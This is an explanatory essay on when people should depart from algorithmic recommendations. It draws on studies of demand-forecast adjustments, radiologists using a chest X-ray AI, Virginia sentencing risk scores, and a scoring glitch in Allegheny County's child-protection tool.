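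Waiting also carries risk. In a follow-up to the CONCERN trial, Columbia University researchers looked at 54 patients who later developed sepsis and whose scores had changed before an unplanned move to intensive care. Everyone who waited more than 36 hours for the move died. The group was small and the sickest patients may have differed in other ways, but a decision to watch should include a time for the next check and a sign that would end the wait.

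When there is no time for any of this, an experienced person in a setting like the nurse's or the lieutenant's can reasonably act on the feeling alone, especially if a false alarm would do little harm and a missed danger could kill someone.

### Does asking for reasons throw knowledge away?

A critic could say that this procedure favors people who are good at explaining themselves. The neonatal nurses were right before they could give a reason, and a hospital that insisted on one would have treated some infants too late. Wan and colleagues list difficulty describing subtle concerns and justifying them to others among the barriers that stop nurses from getting help for a patient.

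Putting a cue into words can also distort it. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people who watched a video of a bank robbery and then described the robber's face were worse at picking him out of a line-up than people who had not described him. A large replication in 2014 confirmed the effect, though it was small when people wrote the description straight after the video.

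This is a good reason to have the nurse rate her worry before she tries to explain it, and to count the rating even if she never explains it. The Mayo Clinic nurses in Romero-Brufau's study only had to give a number, and CONCERN requires nothing from nurses beyond their usual charting. A doctor's unexplained feeling can even be part of a formal rule. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe one that rules out serious infection in a child only if the doctor has no bad feeling and three other warning signs are absent. It catches 97% of serious infections.

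Trying to explain a feeling also has benefits that the critic leaves out. The neonatal nurses' cues could help other infants only after someone had put them into words, and nobody could question the judges' preference for well-groomed defendants until someone had identified it.

Some real knowledge will still go unused, mostly in decisions that allow no trial step and give people little chance to show that their feelings are accurate. But acting on every strong feeling also leads to errors, as it did when experienced clinicians overrode the rule for brain dysfunction.

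## How far to move from the recommendation

Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether to order a scan. But many systems recommend a number, such as a price, a dose, an order quantity or the probability of a disease, and a person who disagrees can change it by any amount. Someone with a good reason to raise a sales forecast can still make it less accurate by raising it too much, or miss most of the possible improvement by raising it too little.

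### Averaging and adding

Suppose a shop's system uses past sales, prices and the weather to forecast that the shop will sell 200 tubs of ice cream next week. The manager would have guessed 160 for an ordinary week. He has also heard that a festival, which isn't in the system's data, is coming to the park next door. Past festivals there brought about 120 extra sales, so his own forecast is 280. Many people in his position would settle on a number between the system's forecast and their own, such as 240.

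That is too low. The system's 200 is the better estimate for an ordinary week, and the festival adds 120, so he should expect 320, which is higher than either forecast.

The week after, there is no festival. The system forecasts 200 again, the manager thinks 160, and he settles on 180. This time he has no information that the system lacks, so he should have kept the forecast of 200.

| | Festival week | Ordinary week |
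|---|---|---|
| System's forecast | 200 | 200 |
| Manager's own forecast | 280 | 160 |
| Average of the two | 240 | 180 |
| System's forecast plus the effect of private information | 320 | 200 |
| How far averaging moves the forecast | Up 40, when it should be up 120 | Down 20, when it should stay put |

In symbols, let S be the system's forecast, e the difference between the manager's reading of the shared information and the system's, and v the effect of his private information. His own forecast is S + e + v. If he gives it a weight of w, he ends up with

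S + w × e + w × v,

when the best estimate is S + v. Averaging therefore lets in part of his misreading of ordinary weeks and leaves out part of the festival. Changing the weight doesn't help, because the right weight would be 150% in the festival week and zero in the other.

(All this assumes that the manager's view of ordinary weeks adds nothing to the system's. If the system is crude, it might make sense to average the 200 and the 160 first. He should still add the whole 120 afterwards.)

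*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) describes naive advice weighting, in which people give their own prediction a roughly constant weight, whether or not they have valuable private information. In an online experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They tended towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

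The researchers then told participants which inputs the algorithm used. The algorithm was still a black box, but this cut the error by 25%, because people could better judge when they had something to add. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from weighting and had them use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the recommendation, which cut the error by 34%.

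The participants did an artificial task online, so the percentages may not carry over to a real shop. Still, a line under the forecast that reads "based on past sales, prices and weather" is easy to add and would prompt the manager to think about the festival separately.

### How large the adjustment should be

The 120 tubs are also an estimate. If there is a one in four chance that the council will cancel the festival, the festival's expected effect is 90 tubs and the forecast should be 290.

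The manager's adjustment doesn't have to be exact to improve the forecast. It helps whenever sales fall past the midpoint between the original forecast and his new one. If he raises the forecast from 200 to 320, he does better than the system as long as the shop sells more than 260 tubs. If he raises it from 200 to 210 on a hunch, he does better only when sales pass 205. When weekly sales ordinarily vary by 30 or 40 tubs, that is only about as likely as not, and the change can reduce the error by at most ten tubs.

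The best order can also differ from the forecast. Suppose an unsold tub costs the shop $1 and a missed sale costs it $2. If we ignore the usual variation in sales, the shop will need 320 tubs if there is a festival and 200 if there isn't. Each of the extra 120 is worth ordering if the chance of a festival is above 1 / (1 + 2), or about 33%. At a 75% chance, the manager should forecast 290 but order 320. At a 25% chance, he should forecast 230 but order 200. If he changes the order by the same amount as the forecast, he will order 30 too few in the first case and 30 too many in the second.

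### Adjustments in companies

Companies that make and distribute goods adjust forecasts like this all the time. According to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a simple statistical method usually extends each product's past sales into the future, and planners then change the result to allow for exceptional circumstances. A promotion planned for next month would be private information, because the method uses only past sales.

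In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the same team examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

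Planners probably need a definite reason, such as a promotion or a lost customer, to change a forecast by half, but can change one by 3% for hardly any reason. If so, larger adjustments do better because planners had better information when they made them, which is not a reason to make every adjustment larger. Writing about the four companies in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) concluded that adjustment was excessive. They asked forecasters whether making half as many changes would reduce accuracy at all.

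Better accuracy doesn't always mean more profit, so experiments that measure profit are useful. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to go on, but lowered it for mature and declining products, where the tool had years of sales data.

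A later experiment at a car parts chain had much better results. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated how much to stock. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in the journal *Management Science*, this raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

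The two experiments differed in more than one way, so the change of method may not explain the whole swing from loss to gain. But the new method makes sense. A merchant may well have heard that a supplier is about to discontinue a part, but she is much less likely to be good at working out how many each store should then stock. That depends on margins, storage costs and delivery times, which the algorithm already handles. If she changes the forecast, she adds what she has heard and leaves the rest of the calculation alone.

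George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) drew a similar lesson from the first experiment. It suggested that buyers might choose which products to stock and let the algorithm allocate them among stores. Buyers would then have more time to negotiate with suppliers, look for new products or gather more private information, for example at happy hours.

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices, but managers can override them. In two field experiments there, covering around 700,000 products, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that some overrides helped the company and others hurt it. They could predict to some extent which ones would help.

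### Asking only for the adjustment

A company can avoid some of these problems by changing the question it asks planners. Normally it asks, "How many will we sell?" In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) suggest asking how much the forecast should change to account for information the algorithm doesn't use. They call the answer a private information adjustment.

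Asking a planner only for an adjustment to the system's forecast avoids one source of random error. A planner who makes a full forecast has to process the information she shares with the system again, and she does it a little differently each time. Suppose her private information moves sales by V, her random error in reading the shared information is e, and her random error in judging V is u. Subtracting the system's forecast from her full forecast gives the company V + e + u, while asking only for the adjustment gives it V + u.

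For example, let the typical sizes (standard deviations) of V, e and u be 20, 30 and 10 tubs, and assume that they are unrelated. Without the planner, the company's forecast misses by about 20 tubs because of the missing information. If N is the variance of the noise in her answer, and the company gives the answer the best possible weight, the variance of the remaining error is

Var(V) × N / (Var(V) + N).

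If the planner makes a full forecast, N is 900 + 100 = 1,000, and the typical error falls only from 20 tubs to about 17. If she estimates only the adjustment, N is 100, and the error falls to about 9. She has the same information in both cases, but her inconsistency in making a full forecast removes most of the benefit.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the advantage disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. If the ice cream manager always guesses 40 tubs too low for ordinary weeks, the company can learn this and add the 40 back. The advantage also shrinks when people are inconsistent in judging the private information. If u in the example is 30 instead of 10, the errors are about 18 and 17 tubs, so the choice of question hardly matters. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

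Asking for an adjustment works less well if the planner can't separate what she knows from what she sees on the screen. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an alternative by Flicker (2025), which takes managers' full forecasts, corrects them for bias and turns them into a range of likely demand. In eight experiments, some of which used images and sounds as the managers' private information, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms. It could make use of some tacit cues, but a firm would need many of each manager's past forecasts to make the corrections.

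### Radiologists with an AI and a patient's history

When the recommendation is a probability, the equivalent of adding 120 tubs is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of the private fact, as the doctor could do for the patient who had stopped his blood thinner. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how well professionals combine probabilities in their heads in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

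In one experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the case, they saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so when radiologists saw the history, they had information the AI lacked. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

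Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how close these answers came to the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's probabilities and a radiologist's reading would have been more accurate than 86%.

Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not reduce it, even though the radiologists who saw them moved about 18% closer to them. On average, the AI improved readings when it gave a condition a probability near zero and made them worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. It also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the readings of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

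Someone who used the AI's probabilities correctly would not do worse, on average, for having seen them. To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI:

log odds reported = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading).

When someone combines the AI's evidence with their own correctly, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the person's own reading. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Automation neglect alone would have lost only part of the benefit, because someone who moves in the right direction but stops too soon still ends up better off.

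The harm came from a further error, called signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's probability as if it were independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%. The AI, using the same patch, puts it at 25%. Both estimates are above 10%, so each is evidence for pneumonia. Hers raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6, and the AI's raises them by a factor of 3. If she treats the estimates as independent, she multiplies the original odds by both factors and gets 2:1, or 67%.

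That would be correct for two unrelated tests. But both readings are of the same patch, and the more accurate reader put the chance at 25%, so the best estimate is probably between 25% and 40%. With the weights from the experiment, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, she would raise her estimate to about 48%, even though the number she saw was lower than her own.

The radiologists in the experiment did much the same. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them. Simple averaging would have given the radiologist in the example 32.5%, a much better answer than 48%. Averaging failed for the ice cream manager because the festival was private information, and the right forecast was higher than both of the other forecasts. When two people or systems have read the same picture, the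 right answer usually lies between their estimates.

### Why people move too little towards the system

Algorithm aversion, the obvious explanation, doesn't fit these radiologists very well. Before they started, they saw 50 example cases and figures on the AI's accuracy, and only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought the AI was inaccurate.

People also underweight information that comes from other people. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), pairs of participants drew balls from an urn to learn about its contents. Participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. The partner's draws were just as informative as their own, and participants who watched them had no reason to distrust what they saw.

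Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a follow-up on fact-checking. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information and less because they doubted the AI. If so, giving people more statistics on the AI's accuracy won't help much. A radiologist might learn more from seeing her own past estimates next to the outcomes. The radiology researchers cite some support for this from a further analysis, in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

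Telling people which inputs a system uses may not be enough either. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, much as Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told their participants which inputs their algorithm used, but the radiologists still counted the X-ray twice. Perhaps information about a festival is easier to separate from what the algorithm has already used. A radiologist who sees a patch on the X-ray and reads about a cough may form a single impression, and would then have to work out how much of it came from each.

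Unless people can correct such mistakes, it may be better not to combine the estimates. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that AI advice can make decisions worse when people combine it poorly with the information they already have. In the radiology experiment, the best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its probabilities. Results from the fact-checking study favored letting the AI decide when it was confident and giving people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

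A radiologist who does see the AI's 25% could start from it and adjust for the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood, where a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. If such a cough is three times as common among patients with pneumonia as among other patients with the same AI probability, the odds of pneumonia rise from 1:3 to 1:1, and she should report 50%. She should give the opacity no extra weight, since the AI has already used it. But if she can see that it is only the shadow of something on the patient's gown, she has found a specific error in the AI's reading and should lower the 25%.

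## Departing because the aim differs or the system has gone wrong

Most of the overrides discussed so far rested on evidence about the case, either a fact someone could state or a worry they couldn't explain. A person can also accept a system's prediction but reject its recommendation because their aim differs from the one it was built to achieve. Or they may override the system because they have reason to think that it has broken down, or that its developers never tested it on cases like this one.

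### Accepting the prediction and still disagreeing

Suppose a system recommends chemotherapy for an 80-year-old woman with advanced cancer. It predicts that she will live for 11 months with the drugs and eight without them. She would be too ill to go out for five of the 11 months with the drugs, but for only one of the eight without them. The developers ranked treatments by survival time, so chemotherapy comes first.

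If a month of illness is worth a fraction w of a good month to her, chemotherapy gives her the equivalent of 6 + 5w good months, and going without gives her 7 + w. Chemotherapy is therefore better only if w is above 1/4. A woman who puts w at 1/10 should decline it, even if she accepts all of the system's figures. Another patient with the same forecast might accept chemotherapy, however ill it makes her, because she wants to be alive when her grandson is born in ten months.

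Anyone who wants to override a recommendation can ask whether they would still disagree if they accepted the prediction. This woman would still disagree. If her doctor opposes the drugs only because he doubts that they will give her three more months, he needs a reason to doubt that figure. Doubts about a prediction are easily confused with a difference in aims. A doctor who says a patient "wouldn't want all that" may mean that he doesn't expect the treatment to work. He can find out what she wants by telling her the forecast and asking.

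People can also share the system's aim but be harmed more or less by its mistakes. Suppose a hospital admits patients with bleeding in the gut if their chance of a bad outcome is above 5%, which implies that wrongly sending someone home is 19 times as bad as admitting them needlessly. One patient has a 3% chance, but he lives alone, two hours from the nearest hospital. If the distance makes being wrongly sent home twice as bad for him, the ratio is 38 to 1 and his threshold falls to about 2.6%. The doctor should admit him, even though the 3% estimate is right.

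A doctor who would use 38 to 1 for every patient thinks the hospital's threshold is wrong, and she should try to get it changed. If she instead overrides it on her own shifts, whether a patient gets a bed will depend on who is on duty.

### Leniency towards young defendants

Sentencing in Virginia is the best-documented case of officials accepting in part that a score is useful while pursuing other aims. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies, to keep the quarter with the lowest risk out of jail or prison. Judges kept the final say. Age was one of the inputs because young people reoffend more often. On one commercial tool, 18-year-olds score about twice as high as 40-year-olds on average, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018). But courts have long considered young people less to blame, so the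 youth that raises a person's score is also a traditional reason for mercy.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who had the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Judges gave those under 23 a lighter alternative, such as probation, 6 to 7 percentage points more often than they did older defendants. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older ones, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed the score fully.

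Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the judges could tell that these young people were less dangerous than their scores suggested. They built their own model of reoffending, and its predictions didn't help to explain when judges departed from the score. The test is limited, because a model built from court records can't account for what a judge notices in the courtroom. Still, the judges were also more lenient towards women and the unemployed, which fits mercy better than superior forecasting. The version of the paper published in 2024 calls the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives".

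Judges locked up defendants just above the low-risk cutoff more often than those just below it, and those just above were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. A judge who accepts the prediction but still decides not to lock up a 20-year-old therefore has to accept a higher risk of reoffending. Such leniency may help explain why Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending.

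Discretion also allowed a racial disparity that is much harder to defend. Among defendants above the cutoff, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give the lighter alternative to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same scores. A judge may lawfully count youth in a defendant's favor but may not count race against him, and citing only "discretion" doesn't show which he did. So a judge who departs to serve another aim should name that aim and check whether he applied it to the last defendant it fit. Virginia required judges to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines, a rule that at least makes naming the aim routine.

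### Explaining a departure and justifying it

Researchers who score judges against an algorithm can mistake a difference in aims for a bad prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm to decide whom to detain before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. They recognized that judges might care about outcomes the algorithm didn't predict, a problem they called omitted-payoff bias. For example, a judge may release a risky 19-year-old so that he can keep his job, which looks like poor forecasting if researchers count only crimes and missed court dates.

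Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims, including racial equity, and still found large gains. Stevenson and Doleac think that judges' reluctance to jail the young probably extends to bail, so studies of this kind may overstate how badly judges predict. It takes statistical work to tell from a judge's record whether he predicted badly or had a different aim, but the judge can ask himself whether he would release the 19-year-old even if he believed the score.

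A judge's belief that the young deserve leniency may explain why he released a teenager, but it doesn't show that he was entitled to do so. In the bail system that *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines, the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Blame is a proper concern at sentencing, after the defendant has been convicted. A bail judge in that system who releases a teenager out of leniency is using his power for a purpose the law doesn't allow, even if his reasons are humane.

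The woman with cancer isn't bound by a mandate, because the treatment is for her. A competent adult may refuse treatment for a good reason, a bad reason or none. Joe Riley had the same right when he refused treatment for his leukemia, even though his reason was false. The right to refuse lets patients decide, but it doesn't make their decisions wise. A doctor who sees that a refusal rests on a mistake should say so clearly before respecting it.

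An official decides about other people's lives. A child protection worker who believes that the state interferes too much with families can argue for a different policy, but she can't act on her belief by quietly investigating fewer families. Doctors are between officials and people who decide for themselves. A doctor who drops the recommended chemotherapy because his patient prefers comfort is carrying out her aim, but if he drops it because he would prefer comfort in her place, he has substituted his own aim for hers.

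### Must a doctor own the decision?

In October 2026 two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must remain responsible for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, as UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports. But they say treatment is different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Trials skew towards the populations studied, and real patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trial didn't measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone must be accountable for doing so. They add that a doctor who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again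 weighs the options differently from a system that has no stake in the outcome.

The strongest opposing case is an essay published in *JAMA* two months earlier. In it, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to catch its errors is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence, which includes the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a randomized trial in type 2 diabetes. In the trial, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose doctors adjusted it took more than 56. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in medical AI.

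These arguments conflict less than they seem to. In the insulin trial, everyone agreed on what a good dose would achieve, so a doctor who kept changing the AI's dose would probably have caused delays. But the woman with cancer can't learn from a trial how much a month in bed is worth to her. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, responded to the *JAMA* essay by asking whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine (Daily Briefing, *AI and physicians*, 2026). That is a fair question, but it isn't a reason for a doctor to override the test.

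Parsons and Rodman's point about goals is sound, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. A patient could tell an AI what she wants, and it could rank the treatments by her goals instead of by survival. The case for a doctor's ownership then rests on accountability, which doesn't in itself improve anyone's judgment. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that keeping a clinician in charge shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors without being a reliable failsafe. In its example, a doctor thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have needless treatment. If she overrides it, she has to justify skipping the biopsy, and the patient may suffer if the AI was right.

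Her doubt is about whether the nodule is cancer, so owning the decision doesn't help her resolve it. Parsons and Rodman themselves say that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. Their argument works well for a doctor who finds out what the patient wants and stands by the resulting choice, but the records described earlier are a much better guide for a doctor who merely reads the same scan differently.

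### Three ways for a system to be at fault

Someone who would follow the recommendation if they believed the prediction fails the check, but they may still have found a fault in the system.

The simplest fault is a wrong input. If a chart gives a patient's weight as 18 kilograms instead of 81, nobody should trust the dose calculated from it. The remedy is to correct the weight and rerun the calculation, because guessing a better dose would discard everything else the system got right.

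A system can also have correct inputs and a changed population. Suppose developers built a model at a specialist hospital where 30% of patients had the disease, and a local clinic where 5% have it now uses the model. If the disease looks the same in both places, the clinic can correct an estimate by multiplying its odds by

(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.12.

If the model gives a patient a 50% chance, her odds are 1 to 1, which the correction lowers to 0.12 to 1, or about 11%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 20%, the model recommends treating her, but the doctor should decline. The same correction applies to every patient at the clinic, so somebody should build it into the model.

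Finally, a case may be unlike those on which the system was validated. A model tested on adults will still produce a number for a six-year-old. That number may be accurate, but the model's record with adults gives no reason to think so. The doctor then has no reason to defer to the model by default, but also can't assume their own judgment is better, because they may not have treated many six-year-olds either.

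A recommendation that looks absurd is some evidence of a fault. Suppose bad data corrupts 2% of a system's scores, and an experienced user finds half of the corrupted scores absurd, along with 2% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 scores, 100 corrupted ones and 196 sound ones will look absurd, so about a third of the absurd-looking scores are corrupted. That easily justifies two minutes of checking the inputs, but a user who ignored every absurd-looking score would usually be discarding a sound one.

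### A glitch in child protection

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to faulty scores. In August 2016, its child protection hotline began using a tool that scores risk from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items in county records. Call workers use the score when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

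The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and found that most of the errors were small. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

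Workers did better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated families they investigated in this range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

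The workers mostly missed scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, and still investigated a majority of the wrongly labeled cases. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a case just under the cutoff can still be serious. An override also doesn't always mean that the worker distrusted the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the score covers only part of the decision, which also depends on what the caller reports and whether someone has recently investigated the family.

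The workers didn't simply ignore the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova also found much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in the workers' decisions than the algorithm alone would have produced.

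### Physicians who trusted the wrong labels

Two experiments published in July 2026 had a much less encouraging result. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to treat a made-up disease with a made-up drug. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had labeled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

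The labels made no difference to recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

| Drug | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
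|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made the fault harder to detect. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the recovery rates above, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better, so the label would seem right. To detect the error, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated. That may be why the physicians overestimated how well the working drug worked for this group but were almost exactly right about the other, where they had more untreated patients to compare.

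The physicians were reasonable to follow the labels at first. They knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and doctors learn to respect an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against applying the results directly to real clinics. But the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by the time they gave their final ratings, so their early reasons for following the labels don't excuse those ratings, especially for a drug that did nothing.

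### Monitors who missed the largest errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked participants, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had done on a math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, which they could correct before submitting. They changed only 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentile points, compared with 64% of the rest. When they changed an estimate, they moved it less if it was one of the worst. Their final predictions missed by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the estimates unchanged.

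Nothing had gone wrong with the model in this experiment. Some students do far better or worse than their profiles suggest, and the monitors could not tell which ones because they had the same nine facts as the model. They also never learned how accurate their changes were. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to recheck a system's work with the system's own information, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice a corrupted input.

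### Why the call workers did better

The Allegheny workers had information besides the score. They could hear what the caller said and look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct values when the tool had used zeros to calculate the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. They also note that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired afterwards might never have practiced reading the records without a score.

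So the workers may not have noticed that any score was faulty. A worker who saw several earlier reports in a family's file would lean towards investigating, and those same reports would have raised a correct score. She would reach the right decision without thinking about the software. The physicians in the experiments could have discovered that the labels were false only by carefully counting outcomes, which is much harder than reading a file.

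The way an office sets up the task may matter too. Catalonia uses a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and staff either confirm its assessment or change it, without first recording their own. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which suggests that the tool's assessment anchors their judgment. A call worker who has just spoken with a teacher on the phone has some information of her own to compare with the score.

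Plenty of independent material can also lead people to ignore a score altogether. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet which score the officer saw made little difference to an applicant's chances. This protects officers like these from a faulty score, but they would probably also miss most of the benefit of a good one. The Allegheny workers responded more usefully, moving towards the tool overall while still resisting many of its worst errors.

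Their overrides didn't repair the tool. The workers saw only the final number, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have caught the glitch if the screen had also shown the inputs. Showing the inputs might equally have discouraged them from opening the original records. A worker who sees "0 previous reports" but finds four in the file should get that family's score recalculated. She should also tell whoever runs the system, because the same query has probably returned zeros for other families whose files nobody has opened.

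## Judging a single override

A supervisor, a committee or the person who overrode the algorithm may later have to decide whether the override was a mistake. By then they usually know how the case turned out, but the result alone can't show whether the override was justified. That depends on whether it was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

Take the earlier patients on blood thinners, whose estimated 10% chance of a clot in the lung is below the 15% needed for a scan. The chance is 40% for those who have stopped their tablets, which the system can't see, but still 10% for those with a fast pulse. Four overrides could go like this:

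- Justified, with a good result: a man's wife says he stopped his tablets two weeks ago. His doctor orders a scan and finds a clot in time to treat it.
- Justified, with a bad result: a pharmacy record shows that a woman never collected her last prescription. Her doctor orders a scan, which finds no clot, and she has a severe allergic reaction to the dye.
- Unjustified, with a good result: a doctor scans a man only because his pulse is fast. He happens to have a clot, and treatment saves his life.
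- Unjustified, with a bad result: a doctor scans a woman because of her fast pulse, finds nothing, and she reacts badly to the dye.

The man with the fast pulse will be grateful, and his doctor may conclude that she was right to distrust the system. But if she scanned all 400 patients with a fast pulse in the earlier example, she would find 40 clots and order 360 needless scans. Scanning the 50 patients who had stopped their tablets would find 20 clots with only 30 needless scans. A hospital that collected stories of successful overrides could therefore hear twice as many about the bad reason, a fast pulse, as about the good one, stopped tablets.

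### What one failure shows

Scanning patients who have stopped their tablets is justified even though most of the scans find nothing. Other overrides need to be right more often to be justified, but they still fail sometimes. If one kind of well-founded override is right 80% of the time, someone who makes five of them has about a 67% chance of at least one failure.

When the reviewer doesn't know how good the reasons for an override were, a failure is still some evidence that they were poor. Suppose well-founded overrides are right 80% of the time and poorly founded ones are right half the time. A failure is then 2.5 times as likely after a poorly founded override as after a well-founded one.

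| What the reviewer has seen | Chance that the override was well founded | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result | 50% | 29% | 62% |
| The result and convincing notes | 90% | 78% | 94% |

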